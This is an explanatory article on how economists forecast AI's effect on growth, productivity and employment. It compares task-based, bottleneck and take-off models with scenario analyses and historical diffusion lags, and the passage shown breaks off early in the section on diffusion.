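# Forecasting AI's Economic Impact: Assigning Probabilities to Rapid Automation and Slow Diffusion

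## What is being forecast, and what it means for the outcomes to have two peaks

Forecasts of AI's economic impact estimate how much artificial intelligence will change what an economy produces, how many people work, and how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. Banks, international organisations, university economists and AI companies have published many of these forecasts since 2023, mostly for the United States and Europe. Governments care about them because budgets, pension promises and tax codes depend on some assumption about future growth.

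*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects a wide range of estimates. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. At the high end, a model from the research group Epoch AI predicts an increase of 30 points a year. Most estimates from banks and international organisations lie between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

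Averaging numbers that far apart is risky because the truth may lie near one end or the other, and the average would then describe a future that hardly anyone expects. Whether AI's possible effects really cluster near two extremes is an open question, and discussing it requires defining a few terms.

### The quantities

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of the value that each industry adds to the inputs it buys. Two measures of productivity go with it, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* defines both. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and its growth is a remainder:

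TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labour share × growth of labour)

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is about 60 cents of each dollar in the United States, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the AI company's economic scenarios. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent. TFP then grows by 3 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1) = 1.2 percent. Labour productivity grows by about 2 percent, and the extra 0.8 percentage points come from each worker having more capital.

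The same view of AI therefore gives a smaller figure for TFP growth than for labour productivity growth. One OECD estimate for the United States in Cunningham's collection is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes only from using different measures. A boom in building data centres can also raise GDP for years with little effect on TFP, because data centres count as capital.

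The two usual measures of the job market, the participation rate and the unemployment rate, can move very differently. The labour force consists of people who have a job or are looking for one, and the Census Bureau defines the participation rate as the labour force's share of the population aged 16 and over. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without work. Under the definition in the Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Glossary of Labor Force Terms Used in the Current Population Survey*, people count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have made specific efforts to find it in the past four weeks.

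If 590 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 30 are looking for work, labour force participation is 62 percent and unemployment is 4.8 percent. If 50 of the workers then lose their jobs to AI and all look for new ones, unemployment rises to 12.9 percent and participation stays the same. If they all give up on finding work instead, unemployment rises only to 5.3 percent, but participation falls to 57 percent. This is one reason *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other forecasters, uses participation as its main measure of the labour market.

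### Levels and growth rates

"AI will add 7 percent to GDP" and "AI will add 7 percent a year to GDP" are very different claims, and press reports sometimes confuse them. If output multiplies by M over T years, the annual growth rate is M^(1/T) − 1. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times larger in 15 years grows by 16.6 percent a year. Output doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent annual growth, in 20 years at 3.5 percent, in about five years at 15 percent, and in a little over two and a half years at 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive growth".

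A technology can raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate from then on. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek calculated both cases in 2023, as Cunningham summarises. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, which gives a gain of 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent, spread over ten years. Without AI, productivity would rise by about a third in 20 years. With the one-off gain, growth returns to its old rate after the ten years, and productivity rises by a little under 60 percent over the full 20. The two cases look much alike in the early years, but if AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one point to growth every year, output nearly doubles over the same 20 years and the gap keeps widening.

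Many forecasts give GDP relative to a "no-AI path", the output the economy would have had without AI. This is a sensible way to isolate AI's contribution in a model, but nobody will be able to observe it. If people are to check a forecast afterwards, its outcomes need to be defined in quantities that statistical agencies publish.

### Rapid automation and slow diffusion

Rapid automation is the outcome in which AI takes over a large share of work within about a decade and output or employment leaves its historical range. Slow diffusion is the outcome in which AI's effects spread over decades and growth stays near its historical range, however capable the systems are. Put in numbers for the United States, an observer at the end of 2036 could apply these tests:

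- Rapid automation has happened if AI performs at least a quarter of the work, by wage bill, that people did in 2026, and if in addition either GDP growth averaged more than 6 percent a year over the previous five years or participation has fallen below 55 percent.
- Slow diffusion has happened if growth over those five years averaged less than 4 percent and participation is still above 58 percent.

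The cut-offs are conventions, though past data limit the reasonable choices. Karger and colleagues give average growth of 4.06 percent for the boom of 1951 to 1973 and 2.39 percent for 2021 to 2025. Participation was 62 percent in February 2026. An ageing population will lower it regardless of AI, but the economists in their survey expected it to still be near 59 percent in 2050 if AI progress is slow. A fall below 55 percent by 2036 would therefore need some other cause. The condition on AI's share of work helps avoid attributing the effects of, say, a pandemic to AI.

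Growth of 5 percent would meet neither growth test. This gap is deliberate, because if the two definitions left no middle ground, the outcomes would have two peaks by definition.

### A mixture of two scenarios

A mixture distribution combines the probability distributions of two or more scenarios, giving each a weight. Sampling from it means choosing a scenario at random according to the weights, then choosing an outcome at random from that scenario's distribution.

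For an example, take two of the scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute. US GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent above its no-AI path in the modest one and 32 percent above it in the extreme one. The paper attaches no probabilities to them, so the weights here are purely illustrative: 85 percent on the modest scenario and 15 percent on the extreme. The mean is

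0.85 × 1.6 + 0.15 × 32 = 6.2 percent,

which neither scenario predicts. The median is 1.6 percent, exactly what it would be if the extreme scenario had no weight at all. Raising that scenario's weight from 15 to 45 percent leaves the median at 1.6 while the mean climbs to 15.3. At 51 percent the median leaps to 32. A forecaster who publishes only a median can thus triple the odds of an upheaval without changing the published number.

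In practice, each scenario covers a range of outcomes. Suppose those outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the scenario's figure, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point in the modest case and 8 points in the extreme one. The median is now 1.8 percent and the mean is still 6.2 percent. The chance that GDP ends up within one point of that mean is less than one in a thousand.

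A mixture of two scenarios can still have a single peak. In *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) prove the condition for two peaks in the simplest case, where two normal distributions have equal weights and the same spread. The mixture has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards farther out. At the midpoint between the means, the slopes of the two curves cancel. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upwards there, so the mixture dips between two peaks. If the means are closer, both curves bend downwards there, and the midpoint is the only peak.

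The heights of young American men and women together form a single peak, although textbooks often use them as an example of two. The average heights of the two groups differ by 5.2 inches, and the standard deviation within each group is a little under 3 inches. With that much spread, the averages would have to differ by about 6.1 inches to produce two peaks.

When the two groups have unequal weights, they must be further apart to produce two peaks, because the smaller peak can disappear into the slope of the larger one. If both groups have the same spread, a 40:60 split needs a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations, a 30:70 split about 2.7, and an 85:15 split about 3.1. The two scenarios above are 30.4 points apart, so they keep their two peaks as long as the forecaster's uncertainty within each scenario, assumed equal, has a standard deviation below roughly 9.7 points.

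### One mind, a divided crowd, or a long tail

The 85:15 mixture could be the belief of one person who thinks AI will matter either little or enormously by 2030. It could also be the average belief of 100 economists, 85 of them certain of the modest scenario and 15 certain of the extreme one, even though each economist's own belief has a single sharp peak. The undecided person should look for data that distinguish the two scenarios, while a reader faced with a split crowd also needs to know which camp has better grounds for its view.

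Surveys often mix each forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters. Karger and colleagues asked respondents for a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile, fitted a distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. They note that the pooled curve reflects both kinds of spread. Three percentiles are also too few to show whether one person's distribution has one peak or two, because curves of either shape can fit them.

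A lognormal distribution, which has a single peak and a long upper tail, can have the same median (1.8 percent) and mean (6.2 percent) as the mixture with widths of 1 and 8 points. But it puts about 17 percent probability on GDP being between 5 and 15 percent above the no-AI path, compared with 0.3 percent for the mixture. A finance ministry deciding whether to plan for a middling boom mainly needs to know this probability, which it can't work out from the mean and median alone.

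Bimodality, the technical name for having two peaks, is one hypothesis about AI's effects, and a single peak with a long tail is another. Some published forecasts look two-peaked. The investment firm Vanguard, in *AI and demographics*, gives 45 to 55 percent to an AI-driven surge in growth and 30 to 40 percent to AI disappointing, which leaves only 10 to 20 percent for a continuation of the recent past. This is weaker evidence of two peaks than it seems, because a narrow range of outcomes gets little probability under almost any curve, and "like the recent past" may be a narrow range. Project Syndicate's *Beware of Central Economic Forecasts for 2026* describes another shape, with a central case that has at most about even odds and unusually fat tails on both sides.

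The example above makes the case for two peaks look stronger than it is because it omits a third scenario from Korinek and colleagues. In that scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path, which is close to the mean that was said to match no likely outcome. When they put the median answers of 10,980 American adults into their model, the result was also close to this middle scenario. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed the work considered the extreme case more a thought experiment than a scenario. If the middle scenario is likely enough, the distribution no longer has two separate peaks.

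Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so a forecaster's probability distribution may reasonably have one peak for next year and two for 2030.

Two peaks in a chart of survey answers are weak evidence that the underlying distribution has two peaks. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, with two clear peaks. All the students are men, so the peaks don't come from mixing men's and women's heights. Two peaks can appear by chance in a small sample, and panels of economists often have fewer than 175 members. Peaks can also appear when people round their answers to popular numbers.

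### Three questions inside one forecast

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy answers at least three questions. Will AI systems become able to do the work at a cost and reliability comparable to a person's? How fast will firms and public bodies deploy them? How much will a given amount of deployment change output and jobs? Korinek names nearly the same three unknowns in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and expects that we will learn more about all of them in the next year or two.

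Some forecasters who seem to disagree are answering different questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists mostly forecast when its effects will show up in the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

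Fairly high odds on each step can still produce low odds on the whole. If the capability has a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, fast deployment a 50 percent chance given the capability, and a large economic effect a 50 percent chance given both, then rapid automation has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 percent. These numbers are again only an illustration. The condition "given the capability" matters because the steps are linked. Very capable systems might help with their own deployment, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and the chance of fast deployment would then be higher the more capable the systems were.

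AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the spread of forecasts to three disagreements: which jobs AI can automate, whether institutions will absorb it, and whether it can automate innovation. The answer to the third largely determines whether AI brings a one-time gain in the level of output or a lasting rise in its growth rate.

The division also matters for the shape of the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the answer to each question can vary by degree, and the economic impact is the share of tasks AI can do, times the share of those for which firms use it, times the gain on each. A product of several uncertain quantities tends to have one peak and a long upper tail. Two peaks usually require a factor with two distinct outcomes, and a forecaster who predicts two peaks should be able to identify it. For example, AI research might or might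 not become self-accelerating, or a licensing rule might either admit AI to a profession or shut it out.

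## What economic models predict, and which assumptions separate small effects from very large ones

Several of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection, including the lowest, come from multiplying a task's share of costs by the percentage AI saves on it. Daron Acemoglu (2024) starts from Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If contract review accounts for 1 percent of an economy's costs and becomes 30 percent cheaper, the economy can make the same output with about 0.3 percent fewer inputs, so TFP rises by about 0.3 percent. The forecast is the sum of these gains over every task that AI affects.

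### Four numbers multiplied together

Acemoglu's version of the sum is

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms can profitably automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists Acemoglu's inputs as 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent. Multiplying them gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year. The press often reports 0.71 percent, which is the result with a labour share of 57 percent instead of 53.5. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early trials of AI assistants covered tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings where a good decision depends on a lot of context, and allowing for that lowers his estimate to below 0.53 percent.

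Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent into the same formula and get 6.8 percent over the decade, or 0.68 points a year. Their estimate is ten times Acemoglu's because the formula multiplies the inputs, and theirs are 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times his. A reader who finds each of their inputs only slightly optimistic can therefore reach a much lower estimate.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts effects closer to Acemoglu's. Its 2025 estimate keeps his 23 percent figure, doubles exposure to 40 percent, and assumes that the saving rises from 25 to 40 percent over several decades. Because workers adopt the tools gradually, GDP is only 1.5 percent higher by 2035. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, so the result is a one-off rise in the level of output, which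 reaches 3.7 percent by 2075.

The OECD's estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year falls between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Its economists assume a saving of 30 percent per task, close to Acemoglu's, but they also count the gains that pass down supply chains when one industry buys cheaper inputs from another. They then subtract some of the gain because industries that improve slowly become a larger share of GDP. The estimates also depend on the time horizon. An IMF study of Europe uses almost exactly Acemoglu's inputs but spreads the gain over five years, which partly explains its estimate of 0.2 points a year.

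Some of these inputs are out of date because AI has improved. Acemoglu's 20 percent figure for exposure relies on 2023 ratings of what models could do then. Using records of how people used Anthropic's Claude at work in late 2025, Korinek and colleagues find significant use on 14 percent of the economy's tasks, even after counting assistance at half weight and excluding tasks with little use. If actual use of one company's product already covers 14 percent, 20 percent is too low a ceiling for what AI could do over a decade. The 23 percent figure is even less reliable because it comes from a study of computer vision systems, from which we can infer little about general-purpose models that firms can rent.

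Later evidence supports the 27 percent saving better. From field trials and evidence from leading firms, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI cuts costs by roughly 26 to 36 percent on the tasks where people use it. An estimate based on Claude conversations implies a fall of about 80 percent, but a conversation covers only part of a job, and someone usually has to check the result and fit it into the rest of the work.

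Updating the formula's inputs brings its estimate closer to Aghion and Bunel's, but can't produce explosive growth. Even if AI took on every task that people now do, at a saving of 27 percent, the formula would give a one-time gain of 16 percent, or 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The formula is least reliable when AI's effects are large, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes and the formula leaves out the extra machines and data centres that firms would build in response.

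### What happens when tasks become free

The effect of large changes depends most on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, scarce tasks, which economists call bottlenecks, limit total output. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still needs nurses to treat patients.

Suppose a share s of all tasks becomes free and unlimited, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Output is then multiplied by

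(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))

where e is the elasticity. The formula has two parts. Since everyone now works on a fraction 1 − s of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. With half the tasks free, that is twice as much. If the economy had to combine tasks in fixed proportions (e = 0), output would double and go no further. With e above zero, producers can also use the free tasks lavishly to stretch the scarce ones, which multiplies output by a further (1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e)). At e = 0.5 and s = 50 percent that is a second doubling, so output quadruples.

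| Share of tasks that becomes free | e = 0 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11 times | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 18 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, no task is a bottleneck, and an unlimited supply of any one task would be enough for unlimited output. Published estimates fall both above and below 1, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5.

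Spread evenly over ten years, the multiples in the e = 0.5 column amount to 2, 15 and 58 percent of extra growth a year. The multiple rises fastest at the top of the range. Automating 20 percent of tasks instead of 10 raises it from 1.23 to 1.56, but automating 95 percent instead of 90 raises it from 100 to 400, because it depends on the share of work left over, which halves from 10 to 5 percent.

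A difference of about nine percentage points in s can also separate a forecast of slow diffusion from one of rapid automation. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, freeing about 9 percent of tasks over a decade at e = 0.5 raises it to 4 percent, the upper limit for slow diffusion. Freeing 17.5 percent raises it to 6 percent, the minimum for the rapid automation growth test.

"Free" is a very strong assumption, however. Acemoglu expects firms to automate 4.6 percent of tasks. If those tasks became free and unlimited, the bottleneck formula would raise output by about 10 percent, fifteen times his own estimate. When AI makes the affected tasks A times more productive instead of free, the multiple becomes

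[(1 − s) + s × A^(−(1 − e))]^(−1/(1 − e))

With s at 50 percent and e at 0.5, a tenfold improvement multiplies output by 2.3 and a hundredfold improvement multiplies it by 3.3. No improvement, however large, can multiply output by more than 4. The improved half of the economy starts with 50 percent of spending, but its products become so cheap that its share falls to 24 percent after the tenfold improvement and 9 percent after the hundredfold one. Further improvements in the same tasks then add very little to GDP.

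Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) build their account of automation on this effect and call the slow tasks weak links. They infer from evidence on how capital and labour substitute for each other that the elasticity is probably low, and they use a figure below 0.5, according to Korinek and colleagues. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, summarises the historical part of the argument: over a century of data, the stock of tasks not yet automated shrinks at a roughly constant proportional rate, leaving a long tail of tasks that take a very long time to automate.

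In the bottleneck formula, if 1 percent of the remaining tasks becomes free each year, output at e = 0.5 grows at a constant 2 percent a year. Automation can continue for centuries and eventually cover nearly every task without growth speeding up. Growth of 13 percent a year would require about 6 percent of the remaining tasks to become free each year, and growth of 30 percent would require about 12 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires the pace of automation to rise several times over and to stay high as the tasks get harder.

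Jones's fastest scenario reaches a growth rate of 13 percent by 2040 and assumes that AI brings improvements like those in computer chips to the whole economy. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then. The disagreement is about how general-purpose AI will be. If each hard-to-automate task needs its own machine, the past trend is a reasonable guide. But a system that can learn nearly any task would take over these tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

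### Models in which growth takes off

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, names two routes to much faster growth in *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England (Korinek, 2026). One is machines that reproduce themselves, and the other is machines that improve themselves.

When a firm keeps buying machines for the same number of workers, each additional machine adds less output, which limits growth. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears, and output can grow as fast as the economy can build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three drivers of such rapid growth: an AI workforce can expand rapidly, a larger workforce produces more ideas as well as more goods, and a rapid switch to automation itself produces a burst of output.

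Full automation does not guarantee explosive growth, because growth depends on what the machines cost as well as what they can do. As an illustration, suppose an economy that needs no labour reinvests 30 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital yields about 29 cents of output a year, roughly the present US average, the economy grows by 0.3 × 0.29 − 0.05 = 3.7 percent a year. If AI systems and robots were so cheap that a dollar of capital yielded a dollar of output a year, it would grow by 25 percent.

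In Korinek and Suh (2024), tasks differ in how much computation they need, and machines take over each task once there is enough computing power for it. In the paper's baseline scenario for human-level AI, machines can do every task within 20 years and growth rises to about 18 percent a year. Wages fall by about 85 percent, because workers no longer do anything that a machine can't. In the business-as-usual scenario, tasks have no maximum complexity, so some work always remains for people. Nobody has settled whether tasks have a maximum complexity, and an either-or question like this can give a probability forecast two peaks.

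The best-known take-off model is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In it, spending on AI computing improves capabilities, which increases the share of tasks automated. Automation then raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in computing. The model assumes that a planner chooses how much to invest for the long-run benefit of households. With the default settings, economic growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2035.

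Explosive growth in GATE begins well before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent. The model does account for bottlenecks, as its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. Much of its extra growth comes from very rapid investment, which expands the AI workforce year after year.

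Potlogea and Ho tried three ways of slowing growth in the model. They let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, made investors unsure whether automation would ever get past 30 percent of tasks, and kept displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

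GATE's developers don't treat its output as a forecast. Ege Erdil, its lead author, said that he does not predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years and that his timelines for such growth are longer. Potlogea and Ho call the default figure of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion commitment of OpenAI's Stargate project. The gap may mean that investors are too cautious, which Potlogea and Ho consider partly true, or that the model omits an obstacle that investors can see. They list several omissions, including the time firms take to adopt new technology, the robots that manual work would require, and market power.

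A separate argument is that AI could speed up its own improvement, because better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Korinek, with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden, examines this feedback in a May 2026 working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The result depends on whether each round of improvement is larger or smaller than the one before.

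Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which weakens the loop. Korinek and colleagues use estimates for the whole US economy in which each 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas cuts the growth from a given research effort by 2.86 percent. Growth accelerates if each 1 percent increase also raises research effort by more than 2.86 percent, but the acceleration dies out if it raises effort by less.

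When research depends on people and budgets, new ideas raise research effort by far less than the threshold. The response could be much larger when research runs on AI systems that the ideas themselves improve, and the threshold may also be lower within AI research than in the wider economy. Korinek estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms grows 2.5-fold each year, a pace few other fields have matched. The need for physical experiments and the supply of chips could still slow this feedback loop.

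### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek, Charles Jones and their three co-authors at the Anthropic Institute designed their September 2026 model to cover both Acemoglu's view and a take-off. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. On each piece of work, AI either helps a worker or replaces one. The productivity calculation is close to Acemoglu's formula. In the middle scenario, AI can do 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of those, and the gain where they use it is 0.45 in logarithms, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent.

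| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP above no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
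| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Cognitive wages against no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast but happens a few years earlier. AI does 4 percent of the economy's work, compared with 4.6 percent in his forecast, and the saving is almost the same. In the other two scenarios, GDP rises much more than TFP, mainly because firms add capital. Compared with a 2030 without AI, the capital stock is 14 percent larger in the substantial scenario and 56 percent larger in the extreme one.

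The extreme scenario would count as rapid automation if it continued, since AI does 30 percent of all work and growth is far above 6 percent. The substantial scenario fits neither definition, because growth is too fast for slow diffusion and AI does only 12 percent of the work, which is too little for rapid automation.

The labour results arise because changing occupation is difficult. An accountant who loses a job to AI competes at a disadvantage for work as an electrician or a nurse, and the search takes longer when many others are looking too. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 percent in the extreme scenario. Workers in the other occupations do well because the economy needs more of their work and AI can't do it, which is also why weak links limit output. Total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because a 45 percent share of the larger economy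 is worth about as much as a 60 percent share of the smaller one, so essentially all of the increase goes to owners of capital.

Some of these numbers depend heavily on parameters that nobody has measured well. In the standard version of the extreme scenario, the average wage is 10 percent above its no-AI path. It is 9 percent below that path if investors are slow to supply more capital, and 30 percent above it if capital flows in without limit. The split between lower pay and lost jobs is just as sensitive to how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, pay for cognitive work falls by 42 percent and hardly anyone is out of work for long. If wages adjust very slowly, pay for cognitive work rises slightly and 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

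Automated research contributes little in the model, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. The research budget is a share of GDP, so a 5 percent larger economy does 5 percent more research, which raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Better ideas do not lead to more automation in the model. Korinek and colleagues enter any effect of self-improving AI by hand, as a larger gain per task. They call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one of the economists who reviewed the work for Anthropic thought the estimate was too low.

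The model also leaves out robots, business cycles, financial crises, policy responses and catastrophic risks. Falling incomes don't reduce demand in the model, so one round of layoffs can't cause another. The labour force grows at a fixed rate whatever AI does, so people who lose their jobs never stop looking for work. The model therefore can't produce a collapse in participation, one of the two signs of rapid automation, however capable AI becomes, and the lack of one in its results is not evidence that none will occur.

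The institute does not assign probabilities to its scenarios because it intends them for comparing the consequences of different assumptions, and it believes current data do not rule out any of them.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer that such growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which is still at least double the current rate of about 2 percent. Moll has staked $40,000 on this view in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

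Moll and Imas are not sceptical of the technology. They think an explosion in capabilities has already begun, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion in output as well. Their objection is that such models quietly make five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in reality:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
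- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research.

Fast automation across the whole economy is the condition most at odds with the long tail of stubborn tasks. Those who expect double-digit growth reply that it doesn't require automating the whole economy. In GATE, growth reaches 12 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated, even after Potlogea and Ho add their obstacles. This is a good answer to the objection about breadth but not to the one about speed, because in GATE firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation and the pace of automation among nine counterarguments to explosive growth, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. Moll and Imas could accept this modest conclusion without changing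 their forecast.

Whether people keep spending on automated goods is the weak-link question applied to consumer demand. As AI makes some things very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and more on whatever stays scarce. Moll and Imas's examples of what stays scarce are messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a human relationship, and physical inputs in short supply. Potlogea and Ho reply that they expected this effect to restrain growth in GATE but found it weaker than expected. Their result holds as long as AI can eventually do nearly everything. If people insist on human carers, teachers and priests however good the machines are, part of the economy never automates, and output cannot exceed the ceiling given by the earlier formula. Korinek himself lists human connection, sport, religion and the oversight of AI as lasting roles for people.

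Demand and investment are harder to judge because the models mostly assume them. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, workers as a group gain nothing, so the owners of capital have to buy or reinvest the whole increase in output. The reason to expect them to do so is that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and whoever automates their work could capture much of that. Adding investor uncertainty and the limit on what developers earn from research to GATE lowers AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Actual investment is far below even the lower figure, and the evidence so far favours Moll and Imas on this point.

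These growth models, including GATE and the Anthropic scenarios, don't include anything like cyber incidents. Erdil and Besiroglu come closest, listing AI alignment problems among their nine counterarguments. An attack could reduce measured growth by less than the damage it causes, because GDP counts repair work and does not subtract destroyed property. A single attack would therefore have to stop production for a long time to bring growth down from 15 percent to single digits. A constant threat of attacks might reduce growth more, by making firms reluctant to hand their systems over to AI and so slowing adoption.

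Epoch AI expects rapid growth, but it disputes the fifth condition, explosive technology growth, more directly than anyone else. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites official estimates that research by private firms added only about 0.2 points a year to US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year. On those numbers, even a large speed-up in research would add little to growth by itself. Epoch expects the gains to come from AI doing ordinary work, and GATE produces 30 percent growth without modelling any growth in TFP. If Epoch is right, double-digit growth does not require explosive technology growth. Anyone who doubts that firms will invest on GATE's scale has to put more weight on research, in which case Moll and Imas's point still applies.

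In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth sped up enormously after the spread of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. These precedents show that economic growth can speed up and that factories and cities can be built very fast. They are less helpful for predicting timing, because the earlier accelerations took generations and countries that are catching up can copy what others have already worked out.

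### How far a model can take the argument

Those who expect small effects from AI and those who expect very large ones share most of their theory. Moll and Imas can write down a model with explosive growth, and GATE can produce slower growth under different assumptions. Models make it possible to trace a disagreement about growth to particular inputs. The extreme Anthropic scenario raises total factor productivity by 2.1 percentage points a year, compared with 0.07 in Acemoglu's forecast. Nearly all of this thirtyfold difference comes from assumptions about how much work AI can do, how much of that work people give it, how much it saves, and how soon this happens.

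The models do not estimate how likely any of those inputs are. Growth of 30 percent in GATE is not evidence that AI will automate half of all tasks by a certain year, because the modellers supplied the relationship between computing power and automation. Agreement among the take-off models adds little to a single model's result, because most of them share one step, the replacement of labour by something that firms can build in quantity. One participant in the Asterisk debate warns that the further a model gets from the conditions it was made to explain, the greater the risk that one of its simplifications will distort its results.

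Occasionally a model also implies something that can already be checked, as GATE does for investment in 2025, and a large miss is a reason to trust its other results less. But forecasters mostly have to base their probabilities on evidence about the inputs. Korinek and colleagues note that their main inputs are potentially measurable. They also assume less AI use in 2030 than its recent spread would suggest, because earlier technologies diffused much more slowly.

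## How long earlier technologies took to affect output and jobs

A new technology has little effect on a country's output or jobs until it arrives there, spreads to most of its potential users, and changes how they work. Economists have measured how long dozens of technologies took to reach different countries. They know less about how long the later steps take, and most of what they know comes from case studies.

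### Measured lags, and why they have shortened

The main estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries began using a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

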